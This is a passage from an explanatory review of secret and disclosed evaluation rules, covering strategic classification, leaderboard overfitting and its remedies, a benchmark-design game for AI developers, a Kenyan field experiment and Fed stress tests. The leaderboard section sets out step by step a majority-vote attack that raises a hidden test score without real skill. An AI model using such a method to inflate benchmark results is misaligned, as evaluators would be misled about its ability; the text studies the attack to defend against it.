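Lotteries can also save qualified applicants effort. Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified applicants spend on changing their scores. They prove that, under mild conditions on the effort required, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change their score. In the cutoff example, suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and each extra point takes effort worth a tenth of the value of acceptance. A public cutoff of 70 is perfectly accurate, but the effort of applicants who start between 60 and 70 reduces efficiency to 95 per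 cent. If the chance of acceptance instead rises steadily from zero at 55 to certainty at 65, nobody gains by changing their score. The evaluator misjudges 2.5 per cent of applicants, so efficiency is 97.5 per cent.

The evaluator has to keep its promise to use the lottery. Once applicants have left their scores alone, it can judge them more accurately by switching to a fixed cutoff at 60. Braverman and Garg prove that this incentive to switch exists whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule. By contrast, the coin toss in Ederer and colleagues' pay scheme worked even without a commitment. The law may also require the same decision for identical applicants, which a lottery does not guarantee.

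Braverman and Garg suggest replacing the lottery with noisier information. If an unqualified applicant's score comes out as 2 half the time by chance, a rule that accepts every 2 is again right 75 per cent of the time. The evaluator cannot go back on this rule, because it never sees the accurate scores. Braverman and Garg also show that noise can make decisions fairer when one of two equally qualified groups can game more easily than the other, and that it sometimes improves overall accuracy.

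### Telling applicants part of the rule

Evaluators often reveal something about a rule without publishing all of it. A technology firm may tell candidates that the interview will cover certain topics, or a lender may say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this by having applicants assign a probability to each rule the evaluator might be using, after which the evaluator truthfully rules some of them out. Applicants then maximise their chance of acceptance minus the cost of changing their features.

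Partial disclosure can be better than either extreme. Suppose the cutoff is fixed at 68 and each extra point again costs a tenth of the value of acceptance. Applicants think there is a 50 per cent chance that the cutoff is 68, a 12.5 per cent chance that it is 90 and a 37.5 per cent chance that it is 95. The evaluator has three options:

- If it says nothing, applicants will spend up to 5 points of effort to reach 68, so qualified applicants between 60 and 63 fail.
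- If it publishes the cutoff, they will spend up to 10 points, so unqualified applicants between 58 and 60 get in.
- If it says only that the cutoff is not 95, the probability of 68 rises to 80 per cent. Applicants will spend up to 8 points, which is just enough for the qualified ones.

These numbers are adapted from a construction in Cohen and colleagues' proof that finding the best disclosure is computationally intractable when applicants' beliefs can take any form. The evaluator here could also have published a cutoff of 70, so partial disclosure helps mainly when something prevents the evaluator from choosing the ideal public rule.

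One such obstacle is the top of the scale. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, applicants are qualified from 1.9, and raising a score by 1 takes effort equal to the value of acceptance. The best public cutoff is 2, the highest possible score, but everyone who starts above 1 gains by reaching it, so the evaluator is right about only 55 per cent of applicants. The result changes if applicants think there is a 90 per cent chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2. Going from 1.8 to 2 then takes effort equal to 0.2 of the value of acceptance but adds only 0.1 to the chance of acceptance. Only applicants who start above 1.9 gain by going to 2, so the evaluator judges everyone correctly if the real cutoff is 2 and it keeps that secret.

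Announcing a range can also work. Suppose the range is narrower than 10 points, applicants think every cutoff in it is equally likely, and gaining each point still takes effort worth a tenth of the value of acceptance. Applicants then either aim for the top of the range or do nothing. An evaluator with a cutoff of 66 could announce a range of 65 to 70. Everyone from 60 up would aim for 70 and pass, and everyone else would do nothing and fail. If the range were 10 points wide or more, nobody would try to raise their score, and qualified applicants between 60 and 66 would fail.

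The choice between saying nothing and full disclosure also depends on which mistakes matter more. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the cutoff is at or above the true standard, saying nothing never admits more unqualified applicants than full disclosure. They also prove that no policy rejects fewer qualified applicants than full disclosure. A lender worried about defaults may therefore prefer to say nothing, while one that wants to reach every creditworthy borrower has a reason to disclose its rule.

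The result in all these models depends on what applicants believe and how they act on those beliefs. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, Podimata (2025) notes that no model of partial information has become standard.

### When applicants can truly improve

The calculations so far assume that all effort is gaming, but some effort may lead to real improvement. Podimata contrasts a student who moves to another school for a better class rank with one who studies more and may become a better student.

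Suppose applicants in the cutoff example raise their scores by studying, and each point they gain reflects real improvement. The evaluator no longer needs to raise the cutoff. If it publishes a cutoff of 60, everyone who starts between 50 and 60 studies, becomes qualified and passes. A public cutoff of 70 would discourage these applicants, since they cannot reach it, and make those between 60 and 70 study more than the standard requires.

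Secrecy also has a different effect when applicants can study rather than only cheat. If the hidden cutoff is 60 but applicants believe it is 65, those who start between 50 and 55 give up. This was useful when they could only cheat, but now it keeps people who could have become qualified from doing so. If the hidden cutoff is 70 but applicants believe it is 65, those who start between 55 and 60 study until they reach 65. They are now qualified, but the evaluator rejects them along with those who started between 60 and 70.

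Most real criteria can be met either by improving or by gaming them. A student can raise a test score by learning the subject or by memorising likely answers, and a hidden cutoff discourages both if it seems out of reach. To discourage only the memorising, the evaluator has to change what the test measures, for instance by asking questions that memorised answers do not fit. It can then publish the cutoff, so students know how much they need to learn.

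## How repeated scores give away a hidden test

The applicants in classification models mostly guess at a hidden rule from other people's results or last year's cutoff. Developers of machine-learning systems can often do better because they get a score for each version they submit and can use it to build the next one. A held-out test becomes less reliable each time they do this, even if the evaluator never reveals an answer.

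If a developer chooses k models before submitting any of them to a test with n questions, the chance that any score differs from that model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, the chance of an error larger than 3 percentage points is at most about 1 in 33,000. This bound holds only if the choice of models does not depend on the particular questions in the test. A developer who keeps only the changes that raised the score breaks that condition, because each new model then depends partly on the hidden answers. The result is adaptive overfitting, in which a model does better on the test's questions than on others of the same kind.

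### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that raises a score without any knowledge of the subject. Their setting is Kaggle, an online platform for machine-learning competitions, which gives participants the test items but withholds the labels, meaning the correct answers. During a competition, a public leaderboard ranks participants by their best scores. If every label is a yes or a no, the attack works as follows:

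1. Submit k lists of random guesses and note the score of each.
2. Discard the lists that got fewer than half the answers right.
3. For each item, take the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result as a new list.

With 4,000 labels, a random list of answers gets 2,000 right on average, typically give or take about 30. The lists that score above half get about 2,025 right on average, so each of their answers is right about 50.6 per cent of the time. One such list is barely better than guessing, but a majority vote over hundreds of them is more accurate because it combines their small advantages.

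Blum and Hardt prove that, with a probability of two thirds, the final list beats 50 per cent by at least a constant times √(k/n). By a rough calculation, the typical gain is about 0.22 × √(k/n) when k is well below n. With 4,000 labels, the score therefore reaches about 56 per cent after 250 submissions and about 61 per cent after 1,000. The list is still right only half the time on other items.

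A simulation of the attack used 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard, and the attacker did not need to know which 4,000. The leaderboard score improved steadily with more submissions, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50 per cent. Kaggle rounds its scores to about five decimal places, which is far too precise to stop the attack. The attack works as long as scores are accurate to within 1/√n, where n is the number of labels that count towards the public score. For 4,000 labels, that is about 1.6 percentage points.

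An honest analyst can overfit in much the same way by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and a holdout set of another 10,000, kept aside for checking. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a yes-or-no label, all random noise, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. The analyst picked attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those with the same correlation in the holdout set, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set, because checking each attribute against that set had selected attributes that fitted both sets by luck.

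### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose that the analyst should reach the holdout set only through an algorithm, which they call Thresholdout. The algorithm starts with a budget, a fixed number of times it will correct an overfitted result. It then handles each model in the same way:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise.
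3. If the difference is below the threshold, it reports the training accuracy.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it reports the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
5. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 4 percentage points. If a model gets 80 per cent on the training set and 79 per cent on the holdout set, the analyst is told the training score, 80 per cent, and learns only that the holdout score is close to it. If the holdout score is instead 70 per cent, the analyst is told a figure near 70. Adding noise, a technique from research on data privacy, keeps this answer from revealing much about any single holdout example.

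Thresholdout also defeats the majority-vote attack. Random lists score close to 50 per cent on both the training and holdout sets, so the algorithm almost always returns the training score, and the attacker cannot tell which lists scored above 50 per cent on the holdout set.

The number of models the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the size n of the holdout set, provided that the number of overfitted ones grows more slowly than n². In the experiment with random noise, it prevented the overfitting, although its reports could be off by up to 4 points. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiments used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so they support the method in practice, but its formal guarantee does not cover them.

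An evaluator does not need the developer's training data to use this method. The algorithm uses the training accuracy only as a first estimate to check, and the developer could supply another estimate instead. The budget is a more serious limit, because a developer who often overfits will use it up and get no more answers.

### Reporting only clear improvements

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, suits public leaderboards, where only each participant's best result matters. The organiser sets a step size, say one percentage point, and records each participant's best published error rate. If a new submission beats that rate by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new error rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, the participant sees the old rate again.

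For example, suppose a participant's lowest error rate so far is 30 per cent. Submissions with error rates of 29.4 and 35 per cent both get the answer "30", so the participant cannot tell a slight improvement from a failure. A submission with 28.2 per cent gets the answer "28". *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) contrasts this with full disclosure, the usual practice of reporting every score, which does not protect careless participants from overfitting.

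The Ladder works because it can give only a limited number of informative answers. With a step of one percentage point, a participant can set only about 100 new records, however many models they submit. Dwork and colleagues use similar reasoning for a second algorithm, which answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set and stops after a fixed number of yeses. A hundred answers can form 2^100 sequences, but only 166,751 if at most three can be yes, so the limit means they can carry little information about the test.

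Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however hard participants try to exploit it. With 4,000 labels, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this bound by only about 11 per cent, whereas it raises √(k/n) tenfold. They also tested the Ladder against a stronger majority-vote attack, which kept only the random lists that set a new record. Few lists did, because each record is harder to beat by luck than the one before. The published score stayed within the range that the luckiest of k random lists would reach anyway.

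The organiser must choose the step size before the competition begins, which is difficult. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much the errors of the new submission differ from those of the best one so far. They used this version to rerun a Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The rankings hardly changed, and the few changes among the top ten were too small to be statistically significant. Because that competition had little overfitting, the rerun shows that the Ladder would have done little harm, but not that it was needed.

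A participant with several accounts can get around part of this protection, because each account has its own record and so gets its own informative answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, which makes extra accounts useless.

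### The record of real competitions

Kaggle randomly divides each test into a public part and a private part. Participants submit answers for the whole test without knowing which items are in which part. They see only their public scores until the competition ends, and the private scores decide the winner. A large gap between a model's two scores is therefore a sign of adaptive overfitting.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used this arrangement to study 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 scored on plain accuracy. In all but one, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. The exception was a contest in which robots had to recognise floor surfaces, and its organisers confirmed that the two parts of the test were not properly comparable.

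Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10 per cent of submissions. The gaps there were typically below one percentage point. Two more competitions had larger gaps, but one had a public test of only 90 items and the other took all its data from brain recordings of seven people. Such small tests give noisy scores and are also easier to overfit.

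The largest of these competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, a majority-vote attack using the same number of submissions would score about 8 percentage points above chance. In the real competition, public scores closely matched private scores, even among the leaders.

Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting. In the four competitions with the most submissions, they compared the gaps with those that a random division of the test would produce. Most of these competitions had more large gaps than chance would explain. The departure from chance was strongest among the top submissions and weakest among each team's first attempts, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. But the comparison treated similar submissions as independent, and with tests this large, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable.

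Ordinary participants do less damage than an attacker partly because they use scores differently. Blum and Hardt point out that an analyst who only checks whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is in effect following the Ladder, even if the leaderboard reports every score. The majority-vote attack instead relies on tiny score differences among hundreds of useless submissions.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds that real image classifiers tend to be highly similar, which lets a test be reused more. If two models give the same answers on most items, the second score adds little information about the hidden labels, whereas two random yes-or-no lists agree on only about half of the items. Accurate models also allow more reuse than inaccurate ones.

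Tests with many possible answers per item are also harder to overfit, according to theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). That study examined a related problem, in which developers tune a model's settings so closely to validation scores that it performs worse on new data. Ordinary tuning caused no such loss in about 60 per cent of runs, but caused some in the rest.

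The Kaggle results may not carry over to other leaderboards. Kaggle participants knew that the private scores would decide the prizes, so they had little reason to game the public ones. A developer who can submit many versions to a leaderboard and publicise only the best score has more reason to game it.

### Testing some tasks and hoping for all

A private score also cannot reveal weakness in a skill that the whole test leaves out. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an evaluator and an AI developer. A task in the model is a kind of work, such as translating from Welsh, rather than a single question, so developers can specialise in the tested tasks without seeing a test question.

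The evaluator wants a high average score across all tasks, weighted by their importance to society, but can test only some of them. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer gains nothing from work on the others. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed set that omits a task, the developer's best choice can differ from the best choice for society. The theorem does not establish how often this happens or how large the loss is. If work on the tested tasks also improves performance on the rest, the loss may be small.

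One proposal is for the evaluator to wait until the developer has trained the model, then draw a task at random from the evaluator's set and use the result as the score. The developer's best response is to maximise its average score, weighting each task by how likely it thinks the evaluator is to draw it. If the developer thinks the evaluator could draw any task that matters to society, it has a reason to work on all of those tasks. The loss to society is at most 4B × TV. B is the largest difference in score between any two models on any one task, and TV measures how far the developer's probabilities are from the tasks' true importance, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap.

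Drawing the test tasks in secret broadens a developer's effort only if the developer wrongly thinks that untested tasks might come up. Suppose 100 tasks matter equally and the evaluator can test 40 of them. If the developer knows which 40, it will give each a weight of 1/40 and ignore the other 60, just as if the evaluator had published the 40 and averaged the results. The coin toss of Ederer and colleagues relies on the developer's dislike of risk, but the secret draw relies on a mistaken belief about what is tested, which a well-informed developer may not hold and which evidence can correct.

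### How fast the mistake wears off

A score from one task is a noisy way to compare models. Averaging over k tasks divides the variance by about k, but if the evaluator reveals which tasks it used, the developer learns k times as much in each round.

Truong and colleagues calculate how this leakage affects a developer who knows of every task and starts with beliefs that match the tasks' true importance. After the developer has seen m tasks, the loss is at most

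4Bm / (m + |F|),

where |F| is the number of all tasks. The fraction m/(m + |F|) is the weight that the developer's updated belief gives to the observed tasks instead of the original belief.

Since the loss cannot exceed B, this bound is informative only while m is less than a third of |F|. With 1,000 tasks and 20 shown per round, that lasts for 16 rounds, or less than four months on a weekly leaderboard. After that, the loss could still be small, but the bound no longer guarantees it. A tighter version of the same proof halves the bound, which would keep it informative for 49 rounds.

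Both versions assume that the developer is slow to change its original belief. The proof gives that belief as much weight as |F| observations, here 1,000. If it had the weight of only one observation, the bound would be 4Bm/(m + 1), which already exceeds B after the first task.

The developer in the proof also treats every task separately, but a real one might notice a pattern. Suppose the 40 tasks that the evaluator can test are all in English and the other 60 are in other languages. If all 100 tasks were equally likely to come up, the chance that ten independent draws would all be in English would be about 1 in 9,500. A developer who sees ten English tasks in a row could reasonably stop working on the other languages.

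Truong and colleagues simulated the game with data from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test for language models. They used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions to estimate which of eight underlying skills each question requires. The simulated evaluator could ask only questions that required none of four particular skills, which left 90 questions from a pool of 400. The simulated developer had a fixed capacity to divide among the eight skills.

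In a single round of the simulation, a developer who knew of all eight skills and had enough sample tasks to train on divided its effort almost ideally under a hidden draw. Publishing tasks did worse, however many the evaluator published. Over 200 rounds, the loss under hidden draws kept growing if the evaluator never widened its coverage, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. The simulation used real questions and answers but assumed the developer's beliefs and responses, so it is not evidence of how AI companies behave.

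### Adding tasks as the evaluator discovers them

The evaluator can limit the loss by identifying tasks it has been missing, for instance from users' reports of failures, and shifting its draws towards them. What the developer learned from earlier rounds then becomes out of date. If the evaluator shows 20 tasks per round and shifts 10 per cent of its draws each time, the developer's useful knowledge levels off at about 200 observations. With 1,000 tasks, the original bound never rises above two thirds of B.

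In the simulation, the loss first rose and then fell when the evaluator corrected its coverage in this way, and faster correction kept it lower. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. Writing new questions for the same tasks would not lower the loss in this way, because the developer could go on ignoring all other tasks. Some loss may also remain if each correction covers only a narrow group of tasks.

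It is less clear how many tasks an evaluator should use in each round. Truong and colleagues derive a formula for balancing noise in the scores against leakage, but it was only a rough guide in their simulation. When the evaluator shifted 1 per cent of its draws per round, the formula gave about 10 tasks, but the best number was 3. At 10 per cent, it gave about 12 and the best number was 34, although a wide range of numbers did almost as well.

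Evaluators may also struggle to add tasks quickly enough. HELM, a public collection of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, according to Truong and colleagues, while researchers were producing hundreds every year.

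## Experiments with people

The models and simulations described so far rely on assumptions about how people respond to a rule they cannot see. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) observed people's responses in a field experiment in Kenya. They paid people according to what an algorithm inferred from their phone use, and chose at random who could see its formula. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), gives further details of the design.

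### Paying people to look rich

The experiment imitates digital credit, in which a lender's app records how applicants use their phones and turns the data into a credit score. At the time, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Keeping the scoring rule secret does not always protect the lender. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for several months, worked out the algorithm and took $30,000 in one day.

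Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they instead paid participants according to traits such as income or intelligence, as estimated from phone data. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, including the number of calls and texts but not their content.

Each week the app offered participants a paid challenge, which they had to accept before seeing what it was. The type of challenge therefore could not affect who accepted, but it could affect who uploaded their data at the end of the week. The analysis covers only weeks in which a participant accepted the challenge and uploaded their data.

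### What it costs to fake a behaviour

In the first stage, the researchers measured how people normally used their phones and how easily they could change each habit. In some weeks, the app offered no incentive. In others, it offered a reward of random size for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for every text sent in the evening. Some offers were penalties, which seemed to change behaviour less than rewards did.

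To turn these responses into costs, the researchers assumed that each further change is harder than the one before. If x₀ is a person's natural number of texts and x is the number they choose, the change costs them ½ × c × (x − x₀)², where c measures how hard texting is to change. For a reward of β per text, the best choice is

x = x₀ + β/c.

If a reward of β moves a behaviour by Δ on average, c is about β/Δ. The estimates of c were 0.035 for texts sent, 0.48 for calls made and 1.11 for calls received. A reward of one cent per action would lead to about 29 more texts sent, two more calls made or one more call received. Complex features, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts.

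Many of the estimates for individual behaviours were imprecise. In a direct comparison, participants sent 24.5 more texts for each cent offered, but the standard error was 16.1. Taken together, though, the responses were clearly different from zero. Rewarding one behaviour could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them.

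People also differed in how easily they could manipulate their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences distort the evaluation more than uniform gaming would. If everyone sent 20 fewer texts to look rich, the evaluator could correct for this by adding a constant to the formula. But when some people send 5 fewer and others 40 fewer, the number of texts partly measures skill at gaming, which a constant can't correct for.

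### An ordinary rule and a robust one

The researchers then built two rules for each trait. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard regression method that drops weak predictors, and it assumed that people would go on using their phones as before. The robust rule took the expected manipulation into account. With a single behaviour, it chooses the constant α and the weight β that minimise the average of

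(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²,

where y is the payment that the person's true trait calls for. The ordinary rule leaves out the β/c. Since gaming changes the score by β × β/c, doubling a weight quadruples the effect of gaming on the score. The robust rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

For income, the two rules had these weights, in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it (c) | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
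|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |

The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to fake, but cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters. It gave texts some weight because a behaviour that people can manipulate may still carry some information. Excluding the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate removed useful predictors and sometimes made the simulated rules less accurate.

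### How people responded with and without the formula

In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the participant was, for example, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned the trait, the rule and whether the participant could see the rule. Participants with a hidden rule learned only the trait and the maximum reward. The others also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders to show what different behaviour would earn. In one challenge, the payment started at 200 shillings, fell by 1 for every ten texts sent and by another 1 for every ten texts sent or received in the evening, and rose by 5 for every ten calls made (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*).

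People who could not see the rule tended to guess wrong about what it rewarded. The ordinary income rule rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Compared with weeks without incentives, participants who faced a hidden rule made about 5 fewer calls and sent about 12 more texts, while those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts. None of these four changes was statistically significant on its own, but the pattern held across all the traits. Only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was hidden, compared with about three quarters when it was visible.

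To compare the rules, the researchers measured the typical gap between each person's payment under a rule and the payment their true trait called for. They pooled eight traits, including marital status and technical skill. The data covered 1,344 participant-weeks (one person's data for one week each) with a hidden rule, 1,246 with a visible ordinary rule and 1,298 with a visible robust rule.

- The ordinary rule had an error of $3.78 when hidden and $4.64 when visible, an increase of 23 per cent (standard error 5.9 points).
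- The robust rule had an error of $3.71 when hidden and $4.13 when visible. The second figure is 9.3 per cent above the error of the hidden ordinary rule (standard error 4.2 points).

Switching to the robust rule thus reduced the loss from disclosure by 59 per cent, although the size of this benefit is uncertain (the standard error is 18.7 points). Among the visible rules, the robust one had an 11 per cent smaller error, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5 per cent and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495), since the comparison used only 90 and 74 participant-weeks. The rules tested relied on preliminary cost estimates, and some of them contained a small error, so the final version might have done slightly better.

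These percentages reflect the noise that gaming adds more than the loss of a good predictor. A regression on ten phone behaviours explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so a rule based on it reduces the typical error by only about 1.5 per cent compared with paying everyone the same amount. The rules for these two traits therefore had little predictive accuracy to lose when they were disclosed. A lender whose score predicts repayment well could lose more accuracy by disclosing it.

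### Why secrecy did less harm than in the loan simulations

Hiding the rules in Kenya made both of them more accurate, whereas hiding a robust rule made it less accurate in the loan simulations by Ghalme and colleagues. The loan rule relied on creditworthy applicants to adjust their features, which they could not do reliably without seeing it. In Kenya, nobody had to change anything to get the right payment. The robust rule there only put less weight on behaviours that were easy to fake, so it also worked well on people who did not change their behaviour.

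When the rule stayed hidden, the robust version was about as accurate as the ordinary one, and possibly slightly more accurate (p = 0.089). When the formula leaked, the robust version suffered less damage. An evaluator can therefore use a robust rule without knowing in advance whether it will stay secret. Björkegren and colleagues recommend such a rule even to policymakers who intend to keep it secret, in case people discover it.

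Companies more often keep an ordinary rule secret and retrain it as people adapt. The researchers simulated this for income and intelligence, using the costs they had estimated. After about four rounds of retraining, the ordinary rule did nearly as well as the robust one. Further rounds made it slightly worse for income and much worse for intelligence, where it ended up less accurate than before any retraining. Each round fits the rule to behaviour that the previous rule produced, and that behaviour changes again once the new rule is used.

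### Predicting the harm from disclosure

The researchers could estimate from the first stage alone how much disclosing a rule would increase its error, without revealing the rule to anyone. This would be useful to a regulator, since a company can hardly test disclosure on a few customers and then make the rule secret again. For the robust rule, the model predicted that the error after disclosure would be 9.8 per cent higher than that of the ordinary rule without any gaming, and the measured increase was 9.3 per cent.

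For the ordinary rule, the model predicted an error of $7.78 after disclosure, but the actual error was $4.64. People gamed the rule far less effectively than the model assumed. The model ranked rules well but did not reliably predict how badly a vulnerable one would fail. A company that used a similar model to argue against disclosure could greatly exaggerate the damage disclosure would do.

The first stage is also expensive. As a cheaper alternative, the researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by these predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs, but even rough estimates could be useful. In the simulated income challenge, Björkegren and colleagues put the error after disclosure at $3.88 for the ordinary rule, $3.64 for a robust rule based on the survey and $3.59 for one based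 on measured costs. In the intelligence challenge, the three errors differed by less than 2 cents.

### One week to learn a secret

Random assignment makes it possible to attribute these differences to disclosure itself, at least over the period of a challenge. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock publicly registered the trial as running from July 2019 to January 2021, but each challenge lasted less than a week, while the fraudster with 30 SIM cards had needed months. They also deliberately limited learning by never giving participants a hidden rule for a trait once they had seen the formula for it.

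The experiment therefore compared a published rule with a hidden one that people had had little time to learn. Björkegren and colleagues describe their estimate as an upper bound on the loss from disclosure, because people may also learn to game the hidden rule over time. This assumes that the published rule would not get worse too, but people who know a formula for years may find easier ways to exploit it. The researchers tried to allow for this by holding focus groups on the best ways to change each behaviour and discussing such methods with participants when they enrolled. These discussions made up for some of the missing experience, but they are a weak substitute for years of practice.

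Participants also had less reason to share information than real borrowers do. They received different challenges each week, so one person's formula was often useless to another, whereas a lender's customers all face the same rule, and the entire market can learn it from a single leak.

The rewards for gaming were also small. Payments averaged about $5, similar to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but under the ordinary income rule, 20 extra calls in a week earned only about 12 cents. This may explain why the income challenge had weak effects. A borrower who could double their credit limit would probably try harder.

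The formula in the experiment also encouraged only gaming, because making more calls does not raise anyone's income. The Kenyan results may therefore make disclosure look worse than it would be where people can respond by really improving.

The Kenya experiment with hidden rules also did not test the coin-toss contracts of Ederer and colleagues, because participants knew neither the possible formulas nor the odds. The main model of Björkegren and colleagues also treats people as indifferent to risk, though they note that uncertainty about the weights would discourage manipulation among people who dislike risk. Testing the coin-toss theory would require telling people the two formulas and the odds, and measuring their attitudes to risk separately.

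Studies of real programmes suggest that larger stakes and more time make a difference. Björkegren and colleagues cite a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, where a census included a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people then underreported owning one by 16 per cent to seem poorer. They could infer from the question that televisions counted, without a published formula. In Colombia, local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a social programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. In Chile, the government banned the sale of an endangered fish, and stricter enforcement helped vendors learn how the inspections worked and evade them better.

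## Firms under secret rules: banks, car makers and websites

The volunteers in the Kenyan experiment had less than a week to learn a hidden rule. Large firms face the same evaluator for years, employ people to predict its decisions and can gain billions by doing so. Their records cover higher stakes and longer periods than any experiment, but nobody assigned the rules at random, and the records include only the gaming that someone detected.

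### What a bank stress test decides

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, tests large banks by estimating how much each would lose in a severe recession. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, described four steps in a speech, *Next Steps in the Evolution of Stress Testing* (Tarullo, 2016):

1. The banks send the Fed detailed data on their loans, securities, trading positions and income.
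2. The Fed writes the scenarios, which are hypothetical paths for variables such as unemployment and house prices.
3. The Fed runs the data through its own models to project each bank's losses, revenues and capital over nine quarters.
4. The Fed publishes the results.

Capital here means the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer any. Regulators express it as a percentage of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Since 2020 the test has determined part of the capital each bank must hold, the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) defines it as

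(starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends,

with the dividends also expressed as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer cannot be lower than 2.5 per cent.

In Tarullo's example, which leaves out dividends, a bank's capital ratio falls from 13 to 8 per cent in the scenario, so its buffer is 5 per cent. Adding the 4.5 per cent minimum for all banks and a 3 per cent surcharge for very large ones brings its total requirement to 12.5 per cent. If its ratio drops below that, the bank faces limits on dividends and share buybacks. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, cutting the projected fall in its ratio by half a percentage point would free $5 billion for its shareholders, whether or not the bank had become safer.

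### Why the Fed kept its models secret

For years the Fed disclosed only parts of its bank stress test. Banks knew in advance which day's balance sheet the Fed would use, but they saw the scenarios only after that day had passed, according to *Transparent stress tests?*, a post on the economics blog Money and Banking. The Fed also published descriptions of its models, but not the full code that calculated losses from a scenario.

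Tarullo gave two reasons for withholding the code. Banks that had it could take on more of the risks that the models measured badly, which would lower their projected losses without making them safer. They might also copy the Fed's models instead of building their own, leaving the whole industry with the same blind spots, which he called a "model monoculture". He accepted that secrecy kept outside experts from checking the models properly. The Fed relied instead on an internal validation group, whose members took no part in designing or running the models.

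Banks objected that they could not plan their capital without knowing how the Fed would calculate their losses. If a bank guessed wrong, the Fed could reject its dividend plans. The Fed responded by letting banks revise those plans after seeing their results. Feldberg and Metrick (2019) report in *Stress Tests and Policy* that bankers still resented what they saw as an opaque process and a loss of control over basic decisions.

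The economist Mark Flannery, who opposed further disclosure, argued that banks would gain little from it because they were already "pretty good at predicting required capital". This weakens the banks' complaint about planning, but it also suggests that they had by then used years of published results to work out much of what the Fed was trying to hide.

Some banks gamed the stress test without seeing the Fed's models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposes publishing the models, gives an example in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). In the late 2010s, banks began to buy "macro hedges", many of them short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. They offered little real protection, because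 a bank would have had to keep renewing them as a recession arrived and the price soared. Fed supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

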